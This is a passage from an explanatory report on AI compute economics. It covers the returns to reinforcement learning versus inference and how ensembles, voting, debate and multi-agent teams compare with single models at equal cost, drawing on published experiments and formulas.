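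Ord had explained the low returns a month earlier, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model can learn from every token, which provides about 3 bits of information for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, an answer marked only right or wrong provides at most one bit, and it may be 10,000 tokens long, or a million for a long software task. Ord concedes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that partial marks would provide more information. A bit about whether the task succeeded may also be worth more than many bits about the wording of a web comment.

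Training is a one-off cost, but if a new ability needs 30 times as many tokens, each use costs about 30 times as much. Ord expects most future gains from reasoning models to carry this recurring cost.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI agreed in February 2026 that more inference is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning, provided the model can already solve the task with enough tokens. But reinforcement learning also lets the model do some tasks it couldn't do before with any number of tokens, and estimates of how much inference can replace a given amount of reinforcement learning don't account for that.

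Its main objection was that the recurring cost doesn't last, because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Because each token cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI's rough overall estimate is that prices fall 5- to 10-fold each year, which would cancel a hundredfold increase in the cost of an answer in two to three years. The objection holds for anyone who can wait, but a customer who always wants the newest ability will keep paying for long answers.

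Epoch AI also considered the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. It complained that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, but Ord cites another version of the chart with relative numbers, which confirm the hundredfold range. A bigger weakness is that there are few data points, all from one company.

Better methods can also change the returns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which Epoch AI cited, tested an improved recipe that gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as the method DeepSeek had used. If OpenAI's slope also doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much reinforcement learning instead of 10,000 times as much. The experiments were far smaller than o1's or o3's training, so this shows only that Ord's figure could change a great deal.

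Cheaper inference should also make reinforcement learning cheaper, because the model has to write huge numbers of answers to learn from. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), which trains a small model to suggest ideas to a model that answers the question, writing and judging the answers took about 94% of a typical training step. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also describes generating answers as a major cost of this kind of training.

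### What newer experiments show

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. Different training recipes had different ceilings. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, a gain that more compute would not have produced with the old recipe.

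Companies have since reported long reinforcement learning runs in which scores reached no obvious ceiling. Microsoft AI's scores rose roughly with the logarithm of compute over thousands of steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reported the same pattern on its training problems, for single attempts and for success within 16 attempts, and steady gains on problems the model had not seen. Meta also penalised long thinking. On the AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further. So some of the benefit of reinforcement learning can come as shorter answers, which lowers the recurring cost that worries Ord. But neither company published enough to calculate how much reinforcement learning gives the same improvement as a given increase in inference.

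The returns to reinforcement learning also depend on pretraining, and a larger pretraining run can increase them. Shen and colleagues trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, using 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a fixed number of points, which was larger for models pretrained on more data. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The best share of the total budget for reinforcement learning rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% in a model with 20 million parameters. Ord's exchange rate is therefore unlikely to be the same for every model.

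Two other experiments showed limits. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and then continued training to step 350. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving with the logarithm of compute, but the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find how best to divide training compute. The best number of attempts at each problem rose with compute, but only up to a point. In one set of runs, 2,048 attempts were no better than 512. They expect such a limit whenever the model and its set of problems stay the same, so a developer with more compute will also need more problems with answers it can check.

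### Fourteen points a year against six

Benchmark progress has been faster since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI finds that the record on its Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. For scale, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The faster trend is a straight line through 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, and the slower one runs through 10 models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. When the faster line begins, it is almost 5 points above the slower one, or about nine months of progress at the old rate.

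This is largely a comparison of two periods. The slower trend ends in February 2025, and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model, so we can't tell from the 6 points how fast ordinary models would be improving today. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1. That date is imprecise because so few models set records, but some of the speed-up may have had a cause other than reasoning models.

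The index also shows roughly how much extra inference improves models of the same generation. Five of the 13 record-setters are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which spend more compute on each question. GPT-5 Pro scored only 0.3 points above GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points above GPT-5.5, although the latter pair's uncertainty ranges overlap. At 14 points a year, 3 points is about 11 weeks of progress. The standard versions improved from 150 to 158.7 in eight and a half months, or about 12 points a year. The Pro versions' extra compute therefore explains little of the trend, though newer standard versions may also use more tokens than older ones.

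### Is this scale or a new method?

Reasoning training began as a new method, and Epoch AI thinks early reasoning models used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. To match o1 on GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its pretraining compute. That is in line with the tenfold saving that probably let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but across several models and tests the multiple could be anywhere from 1 to 100. Cheaper compute alone would not have produced this gain, because earlier models couldn't make good use of long chains of thought.

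Once the method existed, developers could scale it. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, according to Khatri and colleagues, and customers could pay for longer answers. Better pretraining also made the method work better, at least in Shen and colleagues' experiments. The best explanation for the faster progress since 2024 is therefore that the new method gave developers two more ways to use compute, reinforcement learning and longer answers, and they spent heavily on both.

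The gains are uneven. In Epoch AI's study, progress sped up on three of four measures, all of which draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing when it compared an early version of o1 with GPT-4o. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics raised scores in some other subjects and lowered them in others, and Qwen's and Gemma's scores often moved in opposite directions after training on the same problems.

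## How can several models together do better than one?

The simplest way to combine models is to run one model several times and take its most common answer. This added about nine points to the AIME score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Developers can also combine different models, let them read one another's work, or give each one part of a job. How much combining models helps depends largely on whether they make different mistakes, and today's models often make the same ones.

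### Six ways to combine models

Software can average several models' probabilities for the next token and pick a token from the result. All the models then continue from that token. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%, and on the next token the probabilities are reversed. Each model's average loss is 0.92. The averaged prediction gives the correct token 50% both times, for a loss of 0.69. Averaging requires access to the models' probabilities and is simplest when the models divide text into the same tokens.

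In voting, each model answers separately, and the most common answer is chosen. This method uses only the final answers. It works better for numbers or multiple-choice letters than for essays, since no two essays are the same.

In a debate, each model first answers independently, as in a vote, then reads the others' answers and can revise its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the models vote. Five models debating for three rounds write 15 answers, ten of them after reading four others.

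In a mixture-of-agents, several models write drafts. Each model in the next layer reads all the drafts and writes an improved version, and after one or more layers a final model merges the results. Unlike a vote, this can combine the good parts of different drafts, but weak drafts can make the result worse. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) cites earlier work in which several drafts from the best model often beat drafts from a mixture of models.

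A router predicts which model will answer each question best and sends the question to that model, so only one model has to answer. A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the first answer seems uncertain.

An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task among sub-agents. It writes instructions for each one, and they work at the same time. It then combines their reports into a result or assigns more work.

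### What a group gains and what it costs

Averaging and voting work by cancelling errors. If five models in a larger group each misread a problem differently, the right answer may still be the most common one. Routers and mixtures of agents can also draw on different models' knowledge, since one model may know more chemistry and another more law. An orchestrator gains mainly from parallel work. If ten agents can share 80% of a job evenly and one agent has to do the rest, the job takes 28% of the time one agent would need, though no less compute. Each sub-agent can also fill its own context window, so the group can read far more text than one model can hold at once.

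Models that work together also have to write and read one another's messages. If 30 agents each write a 500-token answer and read all the others, they read 435,000 tokens in each round. Sub-agents get only the context the orchestrator gives them, and the orchestrator gets only their summaries, so important details can get lost. Agents also pass on errors. If ten agents work in sequence, each with a 95% chance of getting its step right, and no mistakes get corrected, the final result is right only about 60% of the time.

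### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose eleven models each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least six of them are right:

chance = sum, for k from 6 to 11, of C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11−k) ≈ 75%

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the eleven models. With 101 such models, the chance rises to about 98%. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. If each model has only a 40% chance of being right, voting makes the result worse, and eleven models get the answer right 25% of the time. On questions with many possible answers, a group can do better than this because the wrong votes may be split among several answers, letting the right one win with less than half the votes.

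Real models' errors are not independent. If r is the correlation between any two voters' errors, n voters have the same statistical weight as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Voters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3, eleven voters count as fewer than three, and no number of voters counts as more than 3.3.

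The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question, but it doesn't determine how accurate the majority is. Suppose the same eleven models, each right 60% of the time, all give the same answer on 30% of questions and err independently on the rest. The correlation is 0.3, and the majority is right 71% of the time. Now suppose instead that half the questions are easy, with each model 87% likely to be right, and half are misleading, with each model 33% likely to be right. The average is still 60% and the correlation is still about 0.3, but the majority is right only 56% of the time, worse than one model alone. Each model is usually wrong on the misleading questions, so adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong on them.

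### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated models' errors are by asking nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent voters. The first five models supplied 90% of that.

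The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, with allowance for some items being harder than others, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of counting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent errors. Kohli included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose. The panel might lose less accuracy to shared errors on questions with clearer answers.

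Models' mistakes seem to become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on four-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two good models that both gave the correct answer would be counted as making the same error. Even so, a developer can't assume that models from different companies will give independent answers.

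Chen looked at how often every model fails on the same question. A router, vote or cascade can only return an answer that one of its models gave, so its accuracy can't exceed:

100% − share of questions that every model gets wrong

A test of 67 models from 21 providers found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only about 2%. The 5.2% represents just 17 problems, and its 95% range is 3.0% to 8.1%.

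That still seems to leave room for a good router. On a harder exam, the best of 15 models scored 85%, while a perfect router would have scored 97%. But real routers got almost none of the possible gain. On a mixture of easier tests, a perfect router would have scored about four points more than the best model. A simple trained router gained half a point, well within the margin of error, and two stronger trained routers did worse than always using the best model. When Chen gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, it sent every question to the same model, the best one.

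Some of the apparent room for improvement is probably luck. On a four-choice question, a large group of models will nearly always include one that picks the right letter, even if they all guess, and no router can reliably separate lucky guesses from knowledge. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without the answer choices, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%, which supports this explanation.

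### More agents or different agents?

Since copies of one model tend to share its mistakes, a team of different models should do better than a larger team of copies. Yang, Qu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), using three small models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, on seven benchmarks. They formed teams of 2 to 16 agents that either voted or debated for four rounds. In some teams, each agent also had a different persona, such as "a careful logician". The table shows the results for voting.

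| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best score at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 16 | 65.5% |
| Same model, different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models, same prompt | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models and personas | 2 | 76.9% |

The claim that two diverse agents can match 16 identical ones comes from the last row. But a vote between two agents can't cancel errors, because if ties are settled at random, a pair's accuracy is exactly the average of its members' accuracy. The two-agent result must come from something else, such as better prompts, the choice of models or the way ties were settled. The best scores are stronger evidence, since larger mixed teams can outvote a mistaken member. However, the scores for identical teams are averages over the three models, so a mixed team did not necessarily beat a team made up entirely of the best model.

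Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, turned the effect of team size into a law with two parameters. They named it after Maximilien Ringelmann, who found in experiments in the 1880s that people in larger groups each contribute less effort. The law assumes that the correlation between agents depends on team size N as c × N^(−β), which gives:

effective team size = N ÷ (1 + c × (N − 1) × N^(−β))

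If β is 0, the correlation stays the same however many agents join, and the effective size cannot exceed 1 ÷ c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size keeps growing, but ever more slowly. If β is 1 or more, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents.

They ran teams of up to 30 agents, and the law fitted all 44 combinations of model, test and working method closely. For the three families of open models, fitting it to teams of two, three and five agents predicted the effective size of teams of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5% to 12%. In nearly all the debates β was close to 0, so there was a hard ceiling. These are the ceilings for debating teams:

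| Test | Copies of a 7-billion-parameter model | Copies of a 32-billion-parameter model | Three small models from different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions (MMLU) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Hard arithmetic word problems (GSM) | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Thirty debating copies of the small model gave little more variety on the exam questions than a single copy, and copies of the larger model gave even less. Mixing model families helped, but three families were still equivalent to fewer than three independent agents.

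A low number isn't always bad, because the measure reflects how varied the team's answers are, and thirty agents that all give the right answer also count as one. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether agents were right or wrong on the same questions and again found hard ceilings, so the limit does not come only from agents agreeing on correct answers.

Debate itself added little. On the word problems, the small model alone scored about 10%. Teams that debated gained 16.4 points, while teams whose agents each saw only their own earlier answer gained 18.2. Most of the benefit came from reconsidering an answer, which one model can do by itself. In another condition, agents saw answers to unrelated questions instead of each other's answers, and the team stayed about as varied as when agents only reconsidered their own. Debate used 10 to 45 times as many prompt tokens for each effective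 agent.

If different models know different things, there could still be a lot to gain from combining them well. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration*, estimated the most that a group could achieve. They measured the loss of 71 open models on a set of texts and, for each text, counted only the loss of whichever model in the group predicted it best. They then fitted a formula like the scaling law for single models, with P the total number of parameters in billions:

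single model: loss = 1.11 ÷ P^0.36 + 2.21

group of models: loss = 2.02 ÷ P^0.35 + 1.25

Some loss remains however large P becomes, and it is 43% lower for groups of models than for single models. Lu and colleagues stress that this is a theoretical limit, because a real system doesn't know in advance which model will predict a text best. Results from real routers suggest that most of this reduction is hard to achieve. Lu and colleagues' comparison of pairs is more informative about diversity. The remaining loss was 2.23 for two models from the same family, no better than for a single model, but 2.04 for two from different families.

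All these limits apply when several models answer the same question. If an orchestrator assigns ten copies of a model to write ten different parts of a program, their answers aren't put to a vote, and it matters much less that they make similar mistakes. It matters again when one copy has to check another's work, because both may miss the same bug.

### When should a budget go to one agent?

A team of ten has to beat what one agent could do with ten times the compute. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, worked out when this is possible in a simplified model. They measure an agent's edge, meaning how far its accuracy on yes-or-no questions is above chance. A single agent's edge grows with its compute x in proportion to x^β, where β is now a measure of how well one agent uses extra compute. A team's edge grows with the number of agents N in proportion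 to N^s. If N agents share a budget B equally, then:

team's edge ∝ (B ÷ N)^β × N^s = B^β × N^(s−β)

Adding agents helps if s is larger than β and hurts if it is smaller.

The value of s depends on how the team is organised. When many independent agents vote and each has only a tiny edge, the majority's edge grows roughly with the square root of their number, so s is about 0.5. But something has to read all their messages. A model with a context window of 128,000 tokens can read at most 64 reports of 2,000 tokens each. A larger team needs a hierarchy, in which small groups report to agents that report to other agents. In groups of three, a majority vote multiplies a small edge by 1.5 at each level, which lowers s to 0.37:

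s = ln 1.5 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.37

If the agents in each group share 30% of their failures, the multiplier drops to 1.35 and s to 0.27. Unreliable messages can eliminate the advantage. With independent agents in groups of three, if more than one message in six arrives with its meaning reversed, each level loses more accuracy than the vote adds, and a tall enough hierarchy does no better than chance. This sudden change from amplifying a weak signal to losing it is the "phase transition" in the title.

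Liu and colleagues checked these results only in simulations that follow their mathematical model's assumptions. The formula applies to agents that start barely better than chance, though it still identifies what to compare. Training a model to reason lets it make good use of much longer answers, which probably raises β and so makes it harder for a team to beat a single model. We need experiments on real tasks to find out whether teams do better than a single model at equal cost.

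### Averaging models when text is scarce

Developers can also use spare compute to train more models, which may be useful if they run short of new text and have to reuse what they have. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked what a developer should do with unlimited compute and a fixed 200 million tokens of web text.

With the usual methods, training for longer or using a larger model eventually made results worse, because the model memorised its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to new text. Increasing the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, to as much as 30 times its usual value prevented this, and loss then fell steadily as the model grew. The researchers also trained several 300-million-parameter models separately on the same text, changing only their random starting values and the order of the text, and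 averaged their predictions. For each approach that kept improving, they fitted a curve to estimate the lowest loss it could ever reach.

| Approach | Lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One model, usual methods | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger model, strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters, averaged | 3.34 |
| Ever more and ever-larger models, averaged | 3.17 |

Three averaged models, with 900 million parameters between them, beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. To match the lowest loss in the table, the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much text. Better weight decay in a single model had the same effect as 2.29 times as much text, which is about half of this improvement on a logarithmic scale. Averaging supplied the rest. The best group of models also scored 9% higher, on average over three benchmarks, than the best model trained in the usual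 way.

Averaging helps because separately trained models pick up different accidental patterns from the same text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, express this for a simplified kind of model by dividing the error into two parts:

error of E averaged models = shared error + (error of one model − shared error) ÷ E

Averaging several models can't remove the error they share, which comes from the limits of the text itself. The rest of their error differs from model to model and can grow as training repeats the same text. Averaging four models cuts that part to a quarter, so each model can train for longer before the group's results get worse.

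In their experiments with 100 million tokens of text, groups of four models had losses 0.12 to 0.20 lower than single models with the same total size and training budget. But they used no weight decay, which put the large single models at a disadvantage. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained on 100 million tokens, and stronger weight decay and retuned training cut the loss of a model with 257 million parameters from 3.88 to 3.42, a larger gain than the one from averaging. Kim, Kotha and colleagues tuned weight decay for the single models too, so their results are better evidence for averaging.

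Extra compute can also help a single model learn more from scarce text. Xu and colleagues trained single models on a second copy of each passage with random tokens hidden, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, on top of the gain from strong weight decay. Groups of models can also be made without a complete training run for each member. *q0* (2026) describes a way to turn one long training budget into a population of different models, which matched a strong group of separately trained models with far fewer passes over the text.

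The pretraining experiments are the most direct link between spare compute and combining models. A vote among existing models works well only if they make different mistakes, and running more copies of one model doesn't add those differences. In these experiments, extra training compute creates them, because each new random start produces a somewhat different model from the same text. The models don't exchange anything during training, so a developer could train them on separate, smaller clusters, the kind whose rents fell in November 2026.

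A group of eight models takes eight times as much compute to train and run as one of its members. Distillation can remove the extra compute needed to run the group by training a single model on its output, though the developer must still train the group first. Kim, Kotha and colleagues had eight models generate text, then trained a new model of 300 million parameters on that text and the original text. The new model kept 83% of the group's improvement, and its loss of 3.36 was still below the estimated limit of what could be reached by only making a single model larger.

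Nobody has published a similar test at the size of a leading model. The largest experiments by Kim, Kotha and colleagues used 1.6 billion tokens, while GPT-4 was trained on about 8,000 times as many. Their fitted curves predict that the savings in text will persist with more data, but that extrapolates far beyond their experiments. As long as developers can still find good new text, training one model on it may be a better use of the same compute than training several.

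## At equal cost, do teams of models beat a single model?

At equal cost, teams of models usually don't beat a single model unless the job splits into parts that agents can do separately, or the agents can build on one another's tested results. On exam-style questions, the best teams match a single model with the same budget or beat it by a few points. On tasks where each step depends on the one before, teams often do much worse.

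### What has to be equal

A team usually uses more compute than a single model, so a fair test has to give both the same amount. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a team's gain comes from the extra compute. Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, answered 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro once each and got 64.3% right. A mixture-of-agents made of copies of the same model got 71.4%, using roughly 20 times as much compute.

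More than half of that seven-point gain came from using more compute. When the model answered each question ten times and took its most common answer, a method known as self-consistency, it scored 68.7%. Letting the copies read and improve one another's drafts added only 2.7 points to that.

Researchers count budgets in several ways, and the choice can change the result. Tokens are the easiest thing to count, but a token from a 70-billion-parameter model takes almost nine times as much arithmetic as one from an 8-billion-parameter model. Counting FLOP corrects for that. However, it leaves out the time a chip spends fetching parameters from memory, which makes writing a token much slower than reading one. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore estimated running time, using whichever of the two operations is slower at each stage:

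time = the larger of (FLOP ÷ chip speed) and (bytes fetched ÷ memory speed)

For their eight Nvidia A100 chips, which serve 16 requests at once, this gives about 0.014 milliseconds to read a token and 0.18 milliseconds to write one. Agents in a debate read far more than they write, so a debate appears to use less compute when measured by running time than by FLOP. Customers care most about price, but prices include profit margins as well as the cost of compute.

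### Questions with one right answer

Debate did worse than mixture-of-agents in the same experiments. The best debating team, with four agents and two rounds, scored 70.0%, 1.3 points more than self-consistency at a comparable cost. Self-refinement, in which one model criticises and rewrites its own answer, did worse than answering once.

Mixture-of-agents achieved most of its gain with about five times the basic budget, but below three times, self-consistency was the better choice. Extra compute helped most on hard questions. On questions the model normally got right less than a quarter of the time, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 13.6% with up to five times the compute, and to 17.4% with 15 to 20 times. On easy questions, it rose only from 94.4% to 96.6%.

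Each score has a 95% range of about 3 points either way, so luck could explain some of these differences. But all the methods answered the same questions, so the differences between them are probably less uncertain than the individual scores. Mixture-of-agents also led on a second benchmark. A bigger weakness is that Llama 3.1 isn't a reasoning model, so it can't use a large budget on one long chain of thought, which was the obvious alternative to a team by 2026.

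*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested that alternative with four models: a Qwen3 model, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Each question required connecting several facts. A single agent could use the whole budget of thinking tokens, while each of five kinds of team divided the same budget among its members. The table shows accuracy for the single agent and three of the teams, averaged over the four models and two benchmarks.

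| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Agents in sequence | Debate | Judge picks from separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With a budget of 100 tokens, no system had room for useful reasoning. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average, though debate nearly matched it at the largest budgets. The budget was only an upper limit, and single agents used much less of it than the teams did. It also didn't count the text that agents read from one another. Counting all the tokens used, including those read, would therefore make the teams look worse.

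Debate beat the plain single agent in some cases. On MuSiQue, the harder benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% in a debate and 41.9% alone with a limit of 5,000 tokens. But prompting the single agent to look for ambiguities and weigh different readings before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so the better prompt gave most of the improvement that debate did.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that agents pass on. The agents write M from C, so M can't reveal anything about Y that C doesn't:

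I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much we can learn about one thing from another. An agent that used its context perfectly would do at least as well as one that saw only the messages. But real models don't use their context perfectly, and the inequality leaves out the work of reasoning. A hard mathematics problem determines its answer, but a model still has to work that answer out. The inequality therefore shows how a team can lose information without proving that the team must do worse.

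To see what happens when a model can't use its context well, they corrupted the text given to Qwen3. When random tokens replaced 30% of the text, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the agents working in sequence did clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences on the same topic hurt both, but the single agent stayed ahead.

### Tasks that take many steps

Searching the web and repairing software give agents more opportunity to divide up the work. The largest controlled test of such tasks is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Its latest version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. All the systems had the same tools and prompts. The table gives the averages for the five arrangements, where a turn is one step of reasoning and response.

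| Arrangement | How it works | Turns per task | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and their outputs are joined without comparison | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate as equals | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns work and checks the results | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator leads, and agents can also message one another | 44.3 | 45.2% |

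On average, then, teams gained almost nothing. The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial research | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
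| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Logs of individual runs show why the results for financial research and Minecraft differ so much. To assess a merger, one agent can read the regulatory news while another reads the company's filings and a third studies the effect on its operations, and none of them has to wait for the others. To craft a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the item. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the agents' messages to each other used tokens that the team needed for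 planning.

The budgets were probably less equal than Kim and colleagues intended. They report matching the systems at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, with extra rounds for single agents to compensate for working alone. But the settings they list allow a single agent at most 10 steps and a centralised team up to 45 across its three workers. They also report that single agents and centralised teams had almost the same success rate, but that single agents had about three times as many successes per token, which implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens.

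If so, the losses on PlanCraft are strong evidence against teams, because the teams did worse even with more resources. The gain on financial research is less certain. A single agent limited to 10 steps may have had to stop before it finished searching, and a fair test would let it continue until it had used as many resources as the team.

Turns rise faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula, in which n is the size of the team:

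turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, almost 22 times as many as one agent takes. With a fixed budget, a large team of this kind would leave each agent very little for its own reasoning. But the formula comes from small teams that discuss their work at length, and a team whose members rarely exchange messages could grow with less added computation.

### How errors spread

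The study's best-known figure is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, while a centralised team limits this to 4.4-fold. This is an estimate, based on logs of the agents' work, of how much extra work their coordination failures cause, not of how often they fail tasks. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as many as single agents, which failed 53%.

Some checking does help. The orchestrator in centralised teams often noticed when an agent had left out something established earlier, and such omissions fell to 8.3%, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. In hybrid teams, which had more complicated communication rules, 12.4% of errors were of a new kind: agents misread messages, took on conflicting tasks or lost track of the current state of the work. The independent teams did badly partly because they joined the agents' outputs without a vote, so right answers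 could not outvote wrong ones.

### How well the formula predicts

The first version of the study covered 180 combinations on four benchmarks. Its formula for predicting success explained 51% of the variation in results not used to fit it. The latest version adds software repair and command-line tasks, and its formula explains 37%. A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%. Detailed measurements of how the agents coordinate therefore improve the predictions very little.

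The full formula does better at choosing an arrangement. It picked the best of the five for 87% of combinations left out of the fitting, against 20% for a random choice. But those combinations came from the same benchmarks as the ones used to fit it. Kim and colleagues tried it on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using the web-research benchmark. It chose the hybrid arrangement for all three, but hybrid wasn't the best for any of them. A developer with a new model or a new kind of task would learn more from a small trial than from the formula.

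### Can small models replace a large one?

Teams might also save money by using cheap models. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) tested this with Qwen models on GAIA, a set of questions that require tool use. One small model, the orchestrator, assigned work to a few specialised sub-agents. Well-organised teams matched or beat much larger single models, even when the large models could use the tools directly. Letting the orchestrator reason at length helped most. Longer reasoning by the sub-agents helped little and sometimes hurt, because it could lead them to use tools repeatedly for no benefit.

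These comparisons are based on model size, not cost. A team of 8-billion-parameter models stops being cheaper to run than one 70-billion-parameter model once it processes about nine times as many tokens. Wunderlich and colleagues compared models of these two sizes on MMLU-Pro. The larger model scored 64.3% with one answer per question. No arrangement of the smaller model reached 53%, even with more compute than the larger model used, and at equal compute the smaller model was about 13 points behind.

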